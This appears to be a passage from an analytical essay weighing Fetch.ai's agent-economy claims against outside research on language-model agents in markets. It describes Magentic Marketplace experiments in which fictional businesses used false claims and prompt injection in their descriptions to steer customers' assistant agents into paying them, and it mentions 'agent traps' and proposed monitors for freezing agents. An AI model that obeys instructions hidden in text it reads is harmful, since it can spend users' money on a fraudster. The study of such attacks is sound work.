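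Even the 36,338 figure counts registered agents whether or not they do useful work. To stay registered, an agent only has to pay its fees and renew its entry, which the two agents that exchange greetings could do. Some registered agents may not be running between renewals. Agentverse's free tier has required owners to log in at least every 30 days to keep their agents running, according to *Enhancing Engagement and Search*, but a login doesn't show that an agent has customers.

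Sheikh similarly told VentureBeat that 90% of AI agents never get used because people have no way to discover them. He was talking about agents in general and promoting Agentverse as the solution. Poor discovery may be one reason, but agents may also go unused because nobody wants what they offer.

Completed sales to unrelated customers would be much better evidence of an economy. VentureBeat reports that more than a million users had interacted with Fetch.ai's model, but neither VentureBeat nor Dey and Viradecha give the number or total value of purchases. Dey and Viradecha also note that developers have no dashboard showing their agents' earnings. The largest transaction count with a clear setting still comes from the Agent Worlds trial, where the only buyer was the researchers' own agent.

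### Who controls which parts

The Almanac and the agents' identities are the decentralized parts of the system. Anyone can register an agent without Fetch.ai's approval, run it on their own computer, and find other agents through the ledger. An agent's identity comes from its owner's seed phrase rather than an account with the company.

Fetch.ai runs the parts that most people would use. It provides Agentverse's hosting, search and mailboxes, and it owns ASI:One, whose model is closed-source. A packaging firm in Cambridge could register its agent without permission, but getting customers through ASI:One would depend on how Fetch.ai's search and model select businesses. Sheikh told VentureBeat that Fetch.ai was "building the Google of agents", an odd ambition given his criticism of centralised marketplaces in 2018. The system is still more open than a marketplace with a private register, because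 another company could build a competing search engine from the Almanac's public data.

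## Sheikh's case for agent economies, and what outside evidence says

Sheikh's main argument for an agent economy is that language models can do little in it until something lets them act. "You can talk the talk, but can you do the walk?" he asked in 2024 on the cryptocurrency podcast Thinking Crypto, according to an automatic transcript. In his example of a trip from London to Paris, a model could describe how romantic Paris is but couldn't order the cab, whereas an agent connected to a cab firm's booking system could. The notes to the March 2024 *Fetch.ai* episode of another podcast, Epicenter, made the same point, calling language models "rather passive from an economic perspective".

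Sheikh added that this was only true "right now", and he was right to be careful. Bansal, Hua and colleagues note in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) that Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools, and that OpenAI's Operator shops on websites much as a person would. Models did need a way to act, but the companies that make them have supplied much of it themselves.

Sheikh also told Thinking Crypto that this had been the idea behind Fetch.ai from the start, and that OpenAI's breakthrough was his "I told you so" moment. His claim is about half right. Finding an agent that could do a task was central to the 2018 design, but the agents of that period traded things like sensor readings. The notes to *Fetch.ai*, an early Epicenter interview with both founders, mention delivery robots and useful proof of work but not language models. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) likewise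 says that Fetch.ai's design predates language-model agents and was aimed at connected devices and search.

Language models made such a network much easier for ordinary people to use, because a model can start from a typed sentence. An agent in the 2020 simulation needed an exact formula for its owner's preferences.

### Why many agents, and who owns them

Sheikh expected the largest language models to become a commodity made by "three or four" players, because training them costs so much. He said a "smallish entity" like Fetch.ai would have to "sit above" them. The company launched its own model the following year, which fits poorly with that view, though Sheikh had also predicted a need for many specialist models.

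Sheikh thought the biggest danger in AI was that a large corporation would control it and accidentally get something wrong. If the mistake were in a system that taught itself, nobody outside the company could see it. He proposed recording each agent's actions on a ledger so that regulators could check them. He conceded that a central company could keep the same record, but said "who controls it is the question".

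A shared record would help investigators trace a harmful payment. It would help much less with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because it shows what an agent did but not why. To find out why, someone would still have to examine the model, and ASI:One's model is closed-source.

Sheikh said that people want to keep control of their data and don't want another company running parts of their machine learning. In *The Dawn of the Age of Agents*, Fetch.ai promises an assistant that is "truly yours". Others are also concerned about ownership. In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh describes an MIT project, led by Ramesh Raskar, that aims to keep the network of agents open and prevent a few corporations from consolidating it.

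However, owning an agent could mean several things. A uAgent's owner can move it elsewhere, but an ASI:One user can't move the model that chooses businesses for them.

### "Every agent will have to be hacked"

In a transcript fragment from Epicenter's March 2024 *Fetch.ai* episode, Sheikh accepts that attackers could hack agents but says "every agent will have to be hacked". He compares this to breaking into every wallet separately.

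He is right about stolen keys, since each uAgent has its own seed phrase. But a flaw in the shared uAgents toolkit would affect every agent running that version, and false entries in Agentverse's search index could send many customers to the same fraudster. The 2026 audit also found that Agentverse shares stored secrets among all the agents in an account.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns of "agent traps", which are web pages or other inputs that trick an agent into spending money or revealing private information. An attacker who uses one may not need to break in, and a single trap could catch every agent that reads it.

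The problem gets worse if, as Sheikh forecasts, three or four companies supply the models, because millions of separately owned agents will then have many of the same weaknesses. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same input, and sharing a model is already normal because using different ones costs more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also points to dependence on a small number of cloud providers.

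*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a modelled estimate of what this costs. The measure is the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99% confidence level:

| Group of agents | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing one base model | $782 |

The dollar amounts depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison supports both sides. An agent that shares a base model with others is about five times as expensive to cover as an independent one, but it still needs only about a third of the capital of an agent covered on its own.

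Separate ownership doesn't remove shared faults, but one of the best replies on Sheikh's behalf is that a central platform would have most of the same faults, plus one operator who could fail or misbehave. Owners of separate agents can also change models without asking anyone. The protection this gives depends on how many do, and most people would probably keep the default.

In a later interview, Sheikh discussed identity, verification and trusted lists as ways to reduce scams (Fischer, *Humayun Sheikh on the Agentic Web, Trust, and the Agentic Economy*). These should help against impostors. But somebody has to maintain a trusted list, and if many agents rely on it, it becomes another single target for attackers.

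### What happens when language models trade

Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft researchers released in October 2025, is the closest outside test of the market Sheikh describes. In it, assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive an offer and pay. Bansal and colleagues filled the market with fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

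Each customer wanted one to three items, plus one or two extras such as parking or live music. The researchers scored a purchase as:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal averages $15, the customer values it at $30. The customer then gains $16 by paying $14 at a restaurant that meets every requirement, but loses $10 by paying $10 at one that lacks the requested parking.

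When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The assistants did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results, though the commercial models still beat a simple rule of ignoring the extras and buying from the cheapest business with the right items. The drop supports Sheikh's view that discovery is a large part of the problem.

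But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its loss larger. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. An agent marketplace would therefore gain more from ranking its agents well than from advertising millions of them.

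The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

It is less clear how much accepting the first offer harms customers. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and if the offers here were too, accepting the first did no harm. In a real market, doing so would reward fast replies over good prices. Comparing bids before choosing, as in Fetch.ai's parcel example, is a sensible precaution.

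To test manipulation, the researchers let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the assistant in text it is supposed to read as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often sent all the payments to the dishonest business.

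This is direct evidence against the claim that an attacker must hack agents one by one. The dishonest business got customers' agents to pay it by writing one description, without stealing any of their keys.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Sonnet 4.5's better results suggest that newer models may be harder to fool. But a market needs agents to do more than resist fake awards, and experiments from 2026 still found failures.

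*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) covers markets, such as car repair, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In one-off deals without liability for sellers, trade between the GPT-5.1 agents largely broke down, because sellers regularly made offers on which buyers could expect to lose. Repeated dealing lowered prices and brought buyers back, but sellers then got away with widespread fraud because buyers paid attention mostly to price. Single sellers also attracted the great majority of customers. This result is especially relevant to Agentverse, which had neither dispute resolution nor insurance when the auditors examined it.

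Language models also have trouble in a much simpler market, the double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade whenever two of them agree. According to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of language-model agents converged less well than markets of human traders on the price at which supply equals demand.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports tests in which five agents made proposals and five accepted or rejected them. Designed matching rules helped to prevent market failure, and the results came closest to the designers' intentions when the rules gave agents no reason to misstate their preferences. Ten agents with fixed preferences are much simpler than an economy, but the finding counts against the idea that markets will work well as long as agents can find and pay one another.

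Better individual agents may not be enough either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines the problem of shared models in financial markets. When agents make the same mistake, they change the market they all then respond to, so the error can grow.

### Google DeepMind's warning

*Virtual Agent Economies* reports no experiments of its own, but it discusses this danger at the scale of a whole economy. Tomašev and colleagues ask whether people will design the agent economy or let it emerge, and how easily trouble in it could spread to the human one. They think the current path leads to an unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to automated trading.

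Sheikh would agree with much of this. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards, portable identities for agents, and ledgers that nobody can secretly alter. They also suggest that a special currency for agents might partly insulate the rest of the economy. FET looks like such a currency, but people trade it freely on exchanges, which weakens the insulation.

They disagree with him about how much control the market needs. They propose automated monitors that could freeze an agent or a payment within moments and pass the hardest cases to people. Some authority would have to run the monitors and enforce the freeze, and a network that anyone can join without permission has no obvious candidate for that role. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give another reason for such controls in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that very general intelligence might first appear in a group of cooperating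 agents, and that testing each agent separately could miss it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also complicates the case for personal ownership. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If so, giving everyone an agent wouldn't make them equal in negotiations, because richer people could afford better ones. One proposal in the paper is to give every user the same budget of agent currency for bidding on shared resources, though Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent might still spend it better.

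### Other routes to the same market

Much of the infrastructure for agent commerce now comes from larger companies. Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations backed it by April 2026. An agent using A2A publishes an AgentCard, a file that lists its skills and the web address where it accepts tasks. Other agents, including those built by different companies, can read the card and send tasks to that address.

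A2A originally had no payment system and no trusted way to find unfamiliar agents, as Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper point out in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025). They propose storing AgentCards on a ledger and adding x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Their register would work much like Fetch.ai's Almanac, which suggests the company had identified a real gap.

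An x402 payment adds one step to an ordinary web request. An agent asks a server for some data, and the server replies with a price, the token to pay in and the address to pay. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached. The server checks it, settles it on a blockchain and returns the data.

The seller chooses the token and the blockchain, so neither side needs FET. The car in Fetch.ai's 2019 example could sell its wiper readings this way from an ordinary web server. According to Bansal and colleagues, Google developed its Agent Payment Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including conventional payment firms such as Mastercard and PayPal.

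The case for ledgers still holds for very small payments. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that card processors often charge at least $0.30 per payment, which rules out paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. Fetch.ai's founders wanted a nearly free ledger for the same reason. Xu also argues that agents need a ledger because they can't open bank accounts or go to court, but this is less convincing for agents with owners, since the owners can do both.

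Ruan and Zhang argue more narrowly that companies already familiar with one another can manage without a ledger, but that strangers need a record of past behaviour they can check without trusting whoever compiled it. A public ledger could provide that record, but it would still need honest information about the quality of the work, and Ruan and Zhang leave disputes over quality for later.

Ruan and Zhang judge that Fetch.ai comes closest to their own goals among the systems they surveyed. They complain that its agents take seconds to interact, that its support for tiny payments is limited, and that it can't make payments to several agents succeed or fail together. They are promoting a rival, so they have a reason to stress Fetch.ai's shortcomings. Their own system has no production deployment, and its headline speed of 300,000 to 500,000 transactions per second is only a design target.

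Sheikh was therefore early in seeing that agents would need ways to find and pay one another. But the leading protocols don't depend on his company or its token, and Fetch.ai now has to persuade people to choose its version over the others.

### The ASI Alliance

Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that the "inherent problem" of decentralization is that it is "a lot tougher to do". Developers had to combine services from separate projects, each with its own token, and wouldn't come unless the result was at least as efficient as a central company's. The Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance was meant to fix this. Fetch.ai formed it in 2024 with SingularityNET, an AI research project, and Ocean Protocol, which makes tools for sharing and selling data. Sheikh became its chairman.

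The three projects planned to merge their tokens. FET would be renamed ASI, and holders of the other two tokens would receive about 0.433 ASI for each one. Sheikh denied that this would dilute existing holders. Their share of the total would shrink, he said, but the total would grow as the other projects brought in their value. His argument holds only if the conversion rate reflected what each project was worth.

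Sheikh promised developers "one governance" for the combined technology and hoped it would be "the chain for AI" within twelve months. But he also said the partners didn't want to change how the separate foundations were managed. Those aims were hard to reconcile, because a common token links the projects' finances while each foundation can still make its own decisions.

Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025. A decentralized alliance ought to let its members leave, but a shared token complicates departures. Holders who had already converted their OCEAN now owned a stake in an alliance without Ocean, and developers lost the partner that was supposed to supply the data layer.
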